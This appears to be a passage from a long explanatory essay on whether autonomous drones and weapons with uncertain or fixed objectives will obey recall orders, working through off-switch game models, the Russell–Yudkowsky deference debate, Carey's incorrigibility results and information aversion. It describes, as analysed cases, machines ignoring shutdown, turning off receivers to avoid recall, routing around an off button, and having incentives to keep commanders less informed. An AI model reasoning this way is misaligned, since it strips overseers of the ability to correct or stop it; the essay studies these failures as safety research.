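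In the model, returning on silence gives up pg and continuing risks (1 − p)l, so a system that would have acted alone also does better by continuing. But p can go out of date. The law professor Charles Trumbull, in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), describes a weapon that searches 100 square miles for tanks over 24 hours. It might find a tank in an open field or in a city street, and a bridge that was a lawful target at launch may no longer be one. If there were a 1 percent chance each hour that events made the commander want the weapon back, the chance that she still wanted the mission after 24 hours would be about 79 percent. With a possible harm four times the gain, stopping would then be better than continuing, but a weapon that treats its mission as settled would still be using the value of p from launch.

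Loitering gives the link time to return, and the value of that time depends on what the drone may do when it runs out. Suppose the link has a 10 percent chance of returning in the next minute, and the drone is 99 percent confident that it should continue. Continuing gains 10 points if the drone is right and loses 10 if it is wrong, and aborting scores zero. If the drone must abort when the time runs out, another minute of waiting is worth 0.99 points, because an answer could save the mission. If it may continue, the minute is worth only 0.01 points. A confident drone that is free to continue will therefore hardly wait, while one that must abort may wait too long and needs a time limit.

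For high-stakes actions, Oktenli recommends the stricter arrangement, in which the system holds for a limited time and then aborts if no authorization has come. This also gives a mission-serving drone a reason to keep the link, whereas treating silence as "continue" would give it a reason to lose contact. Oktenli would let a system reposition itself or gather more sensor data on its own, but would require a person's explicit approval for a strike that risks irreversible harm. An enemy with a jammer could then prevent the strike, but the jamming wouldn't force the drone to return home. The commander would lose some strikes she wanted, including some that Ukraine's developers built autonomous drones to carry out.

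## Can a system certain of its mission still need the commander's knowledge?

A system can be completely certain of its objective and still not know whether a particular action would serve it. If the commander knows relevant facts that the system doesn't, the system can gain by letting the commander decide.

### Doubt about goals and doubt about facts

In the off-switch game, the value of the action, U, depends on both what counts as a good outcome and what the world is like. The earlier results for a machine that is certain assume that it knows U, which requires it to be certain of the facts as well as the goal.

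Suppose the reconnaissance drone's objective accounts for ceasefires. Photographs of the bridge are worth 10 points while the fighting continues, and the flight is worth −30 if a ceasefire has begun. The drone has no uncertainty about this scoring, but it took off two hours ago and assigns a 20 percent probability to a ceasefire having begun since then. The commander knows whether one has. The expected value is 2 for flying without asking and 8 for asking, so Δ is 6, the same as for the drone that was uncertain about the commander's objective.

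Doubt about a target works the same way. A weapon may be certain that it should destroy enemy radars but unsure whether a signal comes from a working enemy radar, a decoy, or a captured set that friendly troops now operate. Somebody at headquarters may know which it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note in a footnote that even a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly could need an off switch, because the human may have a key piece of information that the robot lacks. Without that information, the robot could choose something the human knows to be disastrous. Their model doesn't explore this case in detail.

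A system certain of its mission can still benefit from a commander's knowledge if she has better information about whether the mission will succeed. For example, if she stops a drone's flight because the bridge it was targeting collapsed overnight, the drone's score does not fall. News of a ceasefire would not be useful to a drone scored only on its mission, because a ceasefire does not affect that score.

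Doubt about what the commander wants and doubt about the facts are mathematically interchangeable. Garber and colleagues treat the human's preferences as another part of the state of the world, one that she can observe but the machine may not. The difference matters more to engineers, because a commander can report a ceasefire in one short message but can't write down everything she wants.

### The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game

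In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their Partially Observable Off-Switch Game, which proceeds as follows:

1. Chance determines the state of the world, S, according to probabilities that both players know.
2. The human and the machine each receive a private observation. The two observations may be related, and neither has to reveal the whole state.
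3. The machine acts, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision, as in the original game.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which is uₐ(S) if the action goes ahead and uₒ(S) if it doesn't.

A policy is a rule that gives a player's move for each observation. The paper looks for optimal policy pairs, which are those with the highest expected payoff. When the machine bypasses the human in such a pair, it does so because this raises their shared payoff.

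### The File Deletion Game

The paper's main example is a human who wants an AI assistant's help in deleting some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. It can run the code, drop it, or ask her whether to run it, but it can't describe the code to her. Dropping the code is worth zero, and running it is worth:

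| | Legacy code (made for 1.0) | Modern code (made for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 merely fails to delete the files.

If the assistant always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0, the average of +3 and −5 is −1, so she says no. On version 2.0, the average of −1 and +5 is 2, so she says yes. Each of the four combinations is equally likely, so the expected payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

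Suppose the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, but the expected payoff rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Every other pair of policies has a lower expected payoff. The payoff rises because, with version 1.0, she had been refusing legacy code that would have worked, since she couldn't rule out a crash.

So a machine can do best by bypassing a perfectly rational human whose payoff it shares. Theorem 1 rules this out in the original game. Their payoff is still less than the 2 they would get if each knew what the other knew, because legacy code sometimes runs on version 2.0.

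The same numbers fit the reconnaissance drone. This version is only an illustration, with the labels changed:

| | Empty bridge | Soldiers on the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire | +3 | −5 |
| Fighting continues | −1 | +5 |

The drone can see the bridge but can't send pictures, and the commander knows whether a ceasefire has begun. During a ceasefire, a low pass over an empty bridge would help her plan a relief convoy, but one over soldiers could restart the fighting. While the fighting continues, photographs of soldiers are valuable, but a pass over an empty bridge wastes fuel.

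Under the best arrangement, the drone photographs an empty bridge without asking and asks only when it sees soldiers. It is certain of its objective, because it knows exactly what all four outcomes are worth, but it still has good reason to ask half the time.

### When one side knows everything the other does

Garber and colleagues call a player's observations redundant if they add nothing about the state of the world to what the other player's observations already reveal. Their Proposition 4.3 has two parts:

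- If the machine's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine always waits.
- If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the machine never waits.

According to Garber and colleagues, this is because a player with redundant observations has no useful information to add and can do no better than leave the decision to the other player. The better-informed player doesn't have to know the full state. For example, a headquarters that receives everything a drone sees can make the decision even if neither knows what lies beyond the next hill.

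The original off-switch game illustrates the first part, because the human knows her own preferences and the robot has no information that she lacks. A weapon that carried all of headquarters' intelligence as well as its own sensor data would illustrate the second. It would never need to consult headquarters, even if its designers had left it somewhat uncertain about the facts.

Communication can produce either situation. If the drone over the bridge could send the commander its pictures, she could make every decision correctly, and the expected payoff would be 2. If she could instead tell the drone whether a ceasefire had begun, the drone could make every decision correctly, also for an expected payoff of 2. The two links perform equally well, but only the one that carries pictures to the commander gives the drone a reason to wait for her.

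### How extra information can reduce deference

Giving either player more information never lowers the expected payoff of the best policy pair. A machine can always defer to a human who knows everything it knows. Yet Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often.

In one of their examples, the human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant's code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Running the code is worth:

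| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of the version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. Saying yes whenever she sees a 1 would have an average payoff of −0.75, so she says no. She says yes to version 2.0. The assistant does best by always asking, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

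Then she learns the full version number. She still says no on version 1.0, but she now says yes on 1.1, because the possible gain of 3 outweighs the possible loss of 2. This makes her answers worse for code A, since she now allows a loss of 2 on version 1.1 while still blocking a gain of 1 on version 1.0. Over the three versions, asking her about code A is now worth 0 − 2 + 3 = 1, down from 3 before she learned the full number. Running code A without asking is worth 1 − 2 + 3 = 2.

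So the assistant now runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked. The human is better informed and better off, but the assistant defers to her less.

Telling the machine less can have the same effect. In another example, an assistant can try to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. This is always worthwhile if the programmer is a novice but may do harm if the programmer is an expert. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks first unless there are many. If it can't tell some from many, it goes ahead in both cases and asks only when there are few.

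Garber and colleagues also state that letting the machine send more messages can make it wait less often for the human's decision. The example in their appendix ends in a tie between waiting less and always waiting, but slightly reducing both of the smallest penalties in its payoff table breaks the tie in favor of waiting less. They show that restricting the human's messages can have the same effect. In their example, one yes-or-no message from the human lets the machine identify the other cases in which waiting is worthwhile. Without that message, it waits in only one case out of five and switches itself off in the other four. Switching itself off is the more cautious choice, so a drone that waits less often isn't necessarily defying anyone.

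Part of the explanation is that waiting can be a signal. In the File Deletion Game, a human who knows the assistant's policy can infer from its question that the code is modern. But telling the human more or the machine less has surprising effects even if she ignores this clue. The more general explanation is that what each player knows limits the sets of situations in which they can arrange for the action to go ahead. New information makes new sets possible, and the best of them may require the machine to wait more or less than before.

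If the human ignores the clue, giving her more information can lower the payoff. In one example, it falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because she starts refusing actions that the machine would have proposed only when they were safe. A machine paired with such a commander could have an incentive to keep her less informed, which would conflict with the requirement that a corrigible machine not manipulate or deceive its operators.

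### What the model assumes

These examples prove that better information can reduce deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often this happens outside the paper. The examples are a poor argument for withholding information from a rational commander, since under the best policy pair her extra information never lowers the payoff.

The model keeps four assumptions that a military operation could easily break: the game lasts one round, the human is rational, asking carries no penalty, and the human and the machine share a payoff. A drone that serves its mission doesn't share the commander's payoff whenever the commander cares about something outside the drone's objective. Garber and colleagues caution that even a shared payoff may not capture everything a person wants, so a machine that bypasses her to maximize it may still do something she would object to.

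The players must also find the best pair of policies and know that both are following it. Garber and colleagues prove that deciding whether any pair can reach a given payoff is NP-complete, so researchers would generally expect the problem to be intractable in large cases. A drone crew would probably use simpler rules about when to ask.

Other models relax some of these limits. The many-step game by Overman and Bayati includes the off-switch game as a special case. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) combines repeated rounds with a penalty for asking. In this model, the human knows what she values and the robot knows how good its proposed action is.

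In Tong's example, a warehouse robot plans to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that this is dangerous. The move is worth 430 on average if it is safe and −840 if it is dangerous. Her expected value is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. The robot has detected a broken shelf bracket and determined that the move is dangerous. But asking lowers the payoff by 100, and if the operator treats the question as routine, she will approve the move anyway. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the load probably falls.

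If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator learns of the danger from the question and stops the robot. The average gain over never asking is 96 per proposal, even though the robot assigns only a 50 percent chance that she is the kind of operator who would want it to stop. A drone that asks about everything would lose this benefit, because its commander couldn't tell an ordinary request from an alarming one.

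Tong's robot can only go ahead or ask. A drone that could also cancel its own action might avoid some of this harm without anyone's help. Tong also shows that the operator can learn over repeated rounds, either from falling loads or from an earlier question that she ignored. But that learning would come too late if the first mistake were a strike on the wrong target.

### When a recall is informative

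The drone may detect soldiers on the bridge, while headquarters knows facts about the wider war, such as a ceasefire, a friendly patrol nearby, or another unit that has already taken the photographs. Since both have useful information, the drone should act alone in some situations and ask headquarters in others. In the table above, it asks when it detects soldiers because headquarters' knowledge changes the value of the flight from +5 to −5. It doesn't ask when the bridge is empty, because less is at stake and the average result is good.

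An unrequested recall can supply the same knowledge as a "no". For a drone with a fixed objective, it is a reason to stop only under certain conditions:

- The fact behind the recall must change the drone's score.
- The drone must not already know that fact, and must have given it some probability.
- Headquarters must be more likely to send a recall when the fact is true than when it isn't.
- The recall must raise the probability of that fact enough to make continuing worse than stopping.

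*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives a scenario that fails the first condition. Commanders try to recall a unit after a situation calms down, but its objective is to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as contradicting its mission and carries on. The recall may be excellent evidence that the danger has passed, but that makes no difference to a system that must defend either way. It would make some difference if the objective were to defend only while an attack was likely.

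The last two conditions depend on why headquarters sends recalls. Return to the drone that scores 10 for the flight during fighting and −30 during a ceasefire, and suppose it now gives only a 1 percent chance to a ceasefire. Headquarters recalls 95 percent of flights during a ceasefire and 2 percent of other flights. After a recall, the chance of a ceasefire is

(0.01 × 0.95)/(0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.32

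Continuing is then worth about −3, so the drone turns back. Suppose headquarters also recalled drones to save fuel or avoid political embarrassment, and these recalls affected 10 percent of flights when there was no ceasefire. A recall would then raise the chance of a ceasefire to only about 9 percent. Continuing would be worth about 6.5, and the drone would fly on. Those recalls could all be sensible, but each one makes the next recall weaker evidence of a ceasefire. Giving the reason for each recall would avoid this problem, provided the drone could understand and trust the message.

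### Why better onboard sensing weakens the incentive

The commander's knowledge is useful to the drone only as long as the drone can't get it elsewhere. Suppose the drone again gives a 20 percent chance to a ceasefire, but now has a sensor, perhaps one that monitors enemy radio traffic, that indicates whether one has begun. Asking a commander who knows is worth 8 as before. The following table shows how much the drone could achieve by relying on the sensor instead:

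| Sensor accuracy | Value of deciding alone | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than a coin toss) | 2 | 6 |
| 80% | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| 99% | 7.86 | 0.14 |

When the sensor's accuracy is above about 57 percent, Δ is 14 times its error rate, so halving the errors halves the incentive to ask. If the commander's orders were wrong 5 percent of the time, a drone that had to choose between always asking and never asking would stop asking once its sensor was more than 95 percent accurate. At 99 percent accuracy, even with a perfect commander, the drone would decide alone if the delay from asking lost it more than 0.14 points.

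Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a machine still needs a person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner and Cabitza, 2026) cites research that attributes the benefit of combining humans and machines mainly to differences in their information, abilities and errors. A drone whose camera identifies tanks better than any officer would need less advice about tanks, but it would need just as much news from its commander about the wider war, because a camera can't detect a ceasefire. A feed of headquarters' intelligence reports would make the drone less reliant on the commander for that news, even if its camera were poor.

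Headquarters' information may also come partly from the drone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) measures this overlap on a scale from zero, where the person and the AI rely on separate evidence, to one, where the AI's information adds nothing to the person's. In its model, people mistake overlapping evidence for independent evidence and count it twice. A weak AI can then make their decisions worse when the overlap is moderate. A commander could make this mistake if she approved a strike because the drone's report matched an intelligence summary that came from the same drone's earlier report. Her approval would then give the drone little new information.

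The commander will still know some things that no sensor on the drone can detect. If she cancelled the operation ten minutes ago, there may be nothing at the bridge to show it, and the drone can learn of her decision only if somebody sends it a message.

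## Would leaving the objective uncertain make a system reliably obey a recall?

Uncertainty about its objective makes a system more likely to obey a recall, but doesn't make it reliably obey. The system has a reason to obey only while it could learn something from the order that it can't learn more easily on its own. Its designers must also have allowed for the mistake the order is meant to correct. Critics argue that a capable machine will learn enough to stop seeking human input, and that designers can't foresee every mistake.

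### How learning can end deference

Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) compares an assistance game to telling a machine to pursue whatever objective its programmer has sealed in an envelope. If the programmer says the machine has guessed wrong, it stops, because its goal is to pursue the objective in the envelope.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who co-wrote *Corrigibility* with Soares, argues that this fails once the machine can discover the contents another way. The argument appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the reference website Arbital. "Fully updated" means the machine has taken in all the evidence it can get.

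The article starts with a machine that has three candidate objectives, each with a probability of one third, and no outcome that does well on all three. When it starts pursuing one and sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, it concludes that this objective is wrong. It could carry on, switch to one of the other two, aim for a compromise, or shut down and leave the matter to the humans. Shutting down can be best even if the humans are less capable than the machine, because they know the right objective and the machine would have to guess.

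For example, a drone's commander might want photographs of a bridge, an escort for a convoy or a watch on a river ford. She gains 10 if the drone does the right job and nothing if it does the wrong one. If it comes home, she can have the right job done less well by other means, for a gain of 7. The drone is photographing the bridge when a recall arrives, so the photographs can't be what she wants.

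| What the drone does next | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keeps photographing the bridge | 0 |
| Escorts the convoy | 5 |
| Watches the ford | 5 |
| Divides its time between convoy and ford | 5 |
| Returns home | 7 |
| Stays out, learns which job she wants, then does it | 9 |

The last row shows the option Yudkowsky adds. It assumes the drone can identify the right job for certain, perhaps by watching where the commander's troops go, at a loss of 1 point. With this option available, the drone does better by ignoring the recall. If watching sometimes failed to identify the right job, staying out would still beat returning as long as the success rate was above 80 percent.

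The drone can also reach this conclusion before anybody sends a recall. Suppose its engineers have made sure that any recall it receives brings it home automatically. If it keeps its receiver on, there is a one-in-three chance that the photographs are the right job (worth 10) and a two-in-three chance of a recall (worth 7), for an average of 8. If it turns the receiver off at takeoff and works out the right job for itself, it can expect 9. Because it expects to learn the right job later, it has a reason to avoid recall now. Arbital makes the general point that if people can predict that a machine will end up wanting to act without them, a sufficiently intelligent machine, possibly even one that reasons below the human level, can predict it too and will behave as if it had already reached that point.

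Stopping the machine from learning the true objective by observation could remove its reason to defer. It defers because it expects people to act in ways that suit that objective, which makes their actions evidence about it. If those actions suited every candidate objective equally well, a more capable machine could probably find something that suited them all better. If the candidates had no connection to human behavior, the machine would have no reason to defer. It would eventually run out of evidence and maximize the average of the remaining candidates, just as if it had started with one fixed objective.

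A system with a preloaded mission objective is in this position from launch. Its objective is already settled, though it has not studied its commander first, as the uncertain drone does.

### Russell's replies and the crux

In a short exchange with Yudkowsky, also published by Astral Codex Ten, Stuart Russell describes a machine that starts with a weak prior, which spreads probability over many possible objectives, and narrows it gradually. In the meantime, the machine acts cautiously, asks permission and keeps observing. If it ends up knowing what people want, its independence does them no harm. The drone's 9 points are also the commander's, so if the drone's model is right, she gains 2 points from its disobedience.

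Russell also applies the off-switch game to the extra option itself. Staying on to observe is an action like any other, and the human might object to it, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. Unless the machine is certain that she would allow it to stay on, it does best to propose staying on and let her decide. Russell doesn't see a problem if staying on is guaranteed to be harmless. A rational commander who understood the drone's plan would approve it.

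Critics complain that having a system learn its objective only replaces one hard problem with another, since somebody still has to write the rules for inferring what people want. Russell compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing a correct algorithm is progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky agrees that a good learning rule would be much simpler than a full list of human preferences, but denies that this helps with shutdown.

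Yudkowsky's main rejoinder is that any learning rule people can currently state will, he expects, settle on an objective far from what they really want. A machine stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth the trouble, which can happen long before it is certain. With a perfect rule, the machine would be safe to leave running but would still not let its programmers correct it, for example by adding a line of code they had left out.

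To Russell, this sounds like a machine nobody should build, one whose prior rules out all but a few absurd objectives. Even if the prior excludes the true objective, it might include one so close that people would get 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

Evidence can quickly reduce even strong confidence. Suppose the three-job drone is 99.9 percent confident that the commander wants photographs, splits the remaining 0.1 percent between the other two jobs, and expects 2 percent of orders to be wrong. One recall lowers its confidence in photographs to 95 percent, and a second lowers it to 29 percent if errors are independent.

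But suppose a ceasefire has begun and the commander wants nobody to do any of the three jobs. The drone gave this possibility no probability, so both recalls have made it more confident in the convoy and the ford, and further recalls would add to that confidence. Russell's 99.9 percent figure measures closeness by results, and a list of objectives that lacks only one entry, as the drone's does, can still produce a terrible result.

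Alexander didn't side with Russell or Yudkowsky, but said that who is right depends on whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell is right if it can't, and Yudkowsky is right if it can. Yudkowsky's case matters more for a recall order, because a recall is most useful when something unforeseen has happened.

A newer paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), hints at a partial remedy. It studies a human and a robot taking turns acting in a shared environment. It leaves out human actions that would be extremely unlikely under all the robot's hypotheses, but remarks that a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act. A drone that responded this way would stop when it received a recall it couldn't explain.

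A military system can usually find an explanation for a recall. If it allows for forged or garbled orders, it can attribute any recall to one of these, though authentication makes forgery less plausible. Designers could also include the possibility of "something nobody thought of", but they would have to decide in advance how likely it was and how much harm ignoring it would cause.

### Can a machine stay unsure of itself?

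Yudkowsky wants a machine to treat its own reasoning about the objective as possibly flawed, even after it has taken that possibility into account. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveler that they will die in whichever of two cities they choose. A machine in a similar position would conclude that any objective it settled on would be wrong, and that only shutting down would avoid the error. Some unusual decision theories can represent the puzzle, but it isn't clear that any can produce a machine that accepts shutdown.

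*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, an online essay, adds that this sense of being flawed must not fade as the machine learns. A realistic general reasoner would have to become confident about most things but never about some parts of its own thinking. The essay says building one would be an impressive achievement, although it is easy to construct a toy prior that never changes certain beliefs.

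The essay also discusses a more hopeful view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Even a machine that only roughly knows its overseer's preferences knows that she would like it to understand them better. It should therefore help her correct it, and small initial errors would shrink. The essay questions this because engineers can fix only the faults they can see. It compares them to shipbuilders who test a new design on a lake and must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Repeated tests will help them remove the leaks but won't show what a storm does to the hull. Similarly, a drone that accepts every recall on a test range may behave differently after it has learned from several hundred missions.

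Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) have a similar expectation in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, although they support using uncertainty to encourage deference. In an appendix, they expect machines that learn from a slightly irrational supervisor to converge on the supervisor's true preferences and then lose their corrigibility. Designers could freeze the machines' beliefs, but the machines then couldn't adapt to the people they work for. Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far those beliefs can drift from the initial settings, but they don't test this.

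A drone alone over a bridge sees very little of its commander, so the radio may be its only way to learn what she wants. That gives it a good reason to keep the link, which weakens the criticism. The criticism is stronger for a system that learns from years of mission logs or shares data with a whole fleet.

A commander's wishes also change. Suppose a drone learned everything about her wishes this morning, but allows a 1 percent chance each hour that events will turn its mission from a gain of 10 points into a loss of 10. If she always decides correctly and consulting her has no downside, the drone's incentive to defer is 0.1 points after one hour without news and almost 0.6 after six. The drone always has more to learn about her wishes, but only because its designers allowed for them to change, an allowance missing from a drone that treats its mission as settled.

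### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a machine can be uncertain in just the way its designers intended and still ignore a shutdown order. In the paper's game, the machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ (theta) is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the machine decides whether to take it.

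In 10 percent of cases, the programmers make a sign error, and the machine calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It still has the correct probabilities for θ, but it now values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human could tell it about θ would change its choice. A drone that is unsure whether its mission is worth 5 or 500 is in a similar position.

In 5 percent of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. It then ignores the order and loses 50, which contributes 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the total would be at most −0.6 even with perfect results in the other 95 percent of cases.

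Carey then tries several repairs:

| Version of the game | What the faulty machine does | Expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order that the machine may ignore | Ignores it | Negative, whatever she does |
| Hard-coded obedience | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but the machine can route around the button | Avoids the button | Negative, whatever she does |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a sound machine | 0 |
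| Reward equal to what shutdown would lose it | Accepts the button if avoiding it has a small cost, and avoids it if doing so brings a small gain | 0.9 or negative |

The 0.9 comes from a strategy in which the human always recommends the safe action and then orders shutdown. A sound machine takes the safe action and earns 1. A faulty machine heads for the risky action, reaches a point where the order takes effect, and stops, earning 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

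This gain disappears if the machine can reach the risky outcome by a path on which the order doesn't work. The faulty machine expects the human to make occasional mistakes, so it takes that path to avoid them. Similarly, hard-coding a drone to obey ensures that it turns back if it receives a recall, but doesn't stop it from choosing a route behind a ridge where no recall can reach it.

The objection also applies to the safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed, in which a robot obeys blindly at first and checks whether its model can explain the human's orders. Carey imagines a robot that mistakenly gives a better action and a worse one the same label. Its predictions of the human's choices seem perfect, so it passes the check and then carries out the worse action every time. For example, software might record both "return to base" and "return to patrol area" as "return". It would predict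 every order correctly but could still send a recalled drone back on patrol.

Designers could respond by making the machine uncertain about more things, including how its own scoring works. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that an overconfident agent would be hard to correct, and left misspecification to future work. But to cover every possible error, the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Carey points out that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations that were also free of serious mistakes, but a shutdown button is meant for cases where such assurances have failed.

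Carey recommends a small, simple module that monitors for shutdown commands and can override the rest of the system, with code that engineers could verify rigorously. The system must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and preferably a slight incentive to keep it, even if its prior and reward function are wrong. Carey considers such systems quite feasible within the assistance-game framework, but the paper doesn't construct one.

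A fixed objective offers no protection against the sign error. Suppose Carey's machine treated θ as fixed at its average and ignored all recommendations. With the correct formula, the risky action would average −24, so the machine would always play safe and earn 1. A machine that stayed uncertain and used the recommendations would earn about 1.5, because it could take the risky action whenever the human recommended it. With the sign error, both machines would take the risky action every time, so uncertainty would do no extra harm in this game.

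### Getting a machine to serve the commander at all

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the off-switch result applies to a machine already trying to maximize a human's utility, and nobody has solved the difficult problem of building one. The paper also warns that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes. A system that had learned only part of what its commander wanted might therefore resist correction.

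MIRI makes a related complaint about neural networks. As Astral Codex Ten explains, engineers have taught software to fly helicopter aerobatics by writing a model of flight with a few unknown numbers and letting the software estimate them from a skilled pilot's flying. But engineers training a modern neural network have no obvious place to insert an instruction like "serve this person's wishes, which you don't yet know". Russell answers that this is a problem for deep learning, and that future systems may combine neural networks with parts that people program directly.

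How much this matters for a drone depends on its software. If a planner compares routes using explicit scores, engineers can give it several possible scoring rules, with a probability for each. If one large network turns camera images directly into steering commands, engineers may find it hard even to check what the network is uncertain about.

### Why a machine might refuse information

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the machine values what it could learn from the human. Neth gives three reasons why it might not, besides the risk that the human's signals mislead it.

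Designers may want a machine to pay special attention to the worst outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that many people's preferences work this way, and risk-weighted expected utility is a rule that represents such preferences. A machine that uses this rule may avoid evidence because the evidence could be misleading.

Suppose a drone is 90 percent confident that its mission is good, gains 10 points if it is and loses 10 if it isn't, and 15 percent of orders are wrong. After a recall, the chance that the mission is good is still 61 percent. A drone that maximizes expected utility would fly on anyway, so it loses nothing by listening. A strongly risk-averse drone would turn back to avoid the 39 percent chance of a bad mission. But it can calculate before takeoff that most of the recalls it would obey are false. Under a version of the rule that squares the probability of doing at least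 as well as a given outcome, listening scores 5.6 and flying without listening scores 6.2, so the drone prefers to turn its receiver off.

Another reason is that a machine may lack the information to assign exact probabilities. It might instead use a range of them and judge each choice by the least favorable one. Suppose the drone is still 90 percent confident in its mission but knows only that the error rate of its orders is between 5 and 95 percent. If it never listens for orders, it flies, with an expected value of 8. If it receives "stop", its confidence could fall as low as 32 percent, so it turns back. "Go" could lower its confidence just as far, because the enemy might control almost the entire channel. Since the drone would turn back after either message, it prefers not to listen.

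The remaining reason is that a machine may doubt its own ability to learn. Good's theorem assumes the machine is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, but revising them exactly, or even approximately, is computationally intractable in general. Machines can also break down. Neth reports that even the slightest doubt about revising correctly can make it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

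These reasons don't matter if the human is always right and her decision takes effect automatically, because deferring then never leads to a worse outcome, even for a cautious machine. Information aversion becomes a problem when the human's answer might mislead the machine, or when the machine decides for itself how to act on that answer. Both conditions are likely in a drone that weighs recall orders under jamming.

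An obvious response is to avoid building machines that care about risk and ambiguity. Neth finds this reasonable but points out that people care about both and may want their machines to do the same. That seems especially likely for weapons, because their designers have good reason to worry about the worst case.

Neth concludes that anyone trying to prove that machines will defer faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, make a proof possible, but real machines may not satisfy them. Weak assumptions would apply to more machines but prove very little. Assumptions in between might be realistic and still strong enough for a useful proof, but nobody has shown that any are.

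Defenders could say that deference most of the time is good enough. Neth answers that a single failure might be catastrophic and that there is no good reason to think failures would be extremely rare. The dilemma is most damaging to the claim that uncertainty makes AI provably safe, but armed forces don't normally require such proof. Directive 3000.09 requires sufficient confidence, which engineers could also seek through testing and separate safeguards. Uncertainty could add to that confidence even if it doesn't guarantee obedience.

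### Several machines and an adversary

Military systems rarely operate alone. Dable-Heath and colleagues extend the off-switch game to two machines, each of which can take one of two actions or ask a human to choose for it. In an equilibrium, neither machine can do better by changing only its own choice. They call the game corrigible if its only equilibrium has both machines asking the human.

If each machine has a best action regardless of what the other does, a more rational human makes both more willing to ask, as in the original game. But if the machines think they might be in a contest like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best action depends on the other's, a more rational human can make a machine less willing to ask. For example, if two drones from different units might be competing for the same airspace, better training for their commander might make them ask less. Both machines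 still ask under some combinations of belief and human rationality.

In a second version, one machine defends against an adversary, for instance on a computer network. The human sees the adversary's move before advising the defender. If the human is always right, any uncertainty about the relevant payoffs is enough to make the defender ask. If the human answers at random, the defender never gains by asking, and if the human wants the opposite of what the defender wants, the defender never asks. Adding an enemy therefore doesn't overturn the original result, but a commander whose link is jammed may not see the enemy's move in time. Dable-Heath and colleagues also expect machines that face more adversaries and have more possible actions to ask less, because they learn less from each answer.

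### Which problems does a fixed objective share?

| Problem | System unsure of its objective | System with a fixed objective |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing left to learn about the objective | Develops as it learns | Exists from launch |
| An error the designers didn't allow for | Recall may fail for that error | Recall may fail for any error in the objective |
| Avoiding information | Can affect news about the commander's wishes and about the facts | Can affect news about the facts |
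| Building a machine that serves the commander | Necessary | Unnecessary if the machine serves only its mission |
| Teammates with conflicting interests | Can make it ask less | Matters only if it has doubts about the facts |

Most of these criticisms are poor arguments for fixing the objective instead. An uncertain drone may eventually treat a recall as an error, but one that is certain of the commander's intent would do so from takeoff.

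One argument for a fixed mission is that engineers can score photographs of a bridge more easily than they can represent what an officer wants. A bounded mission can also end. Arbital notes that a machine with limited, task-like preferences may have less reason to come into conflict with people. Once a drone has delivered its photographs and has no other goal, a recall can't lower its score. A drone uncertain of its objective might still stay in the air in case the commander has another job for it.

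## How else could a system with a fixed mission be made to stop when told?

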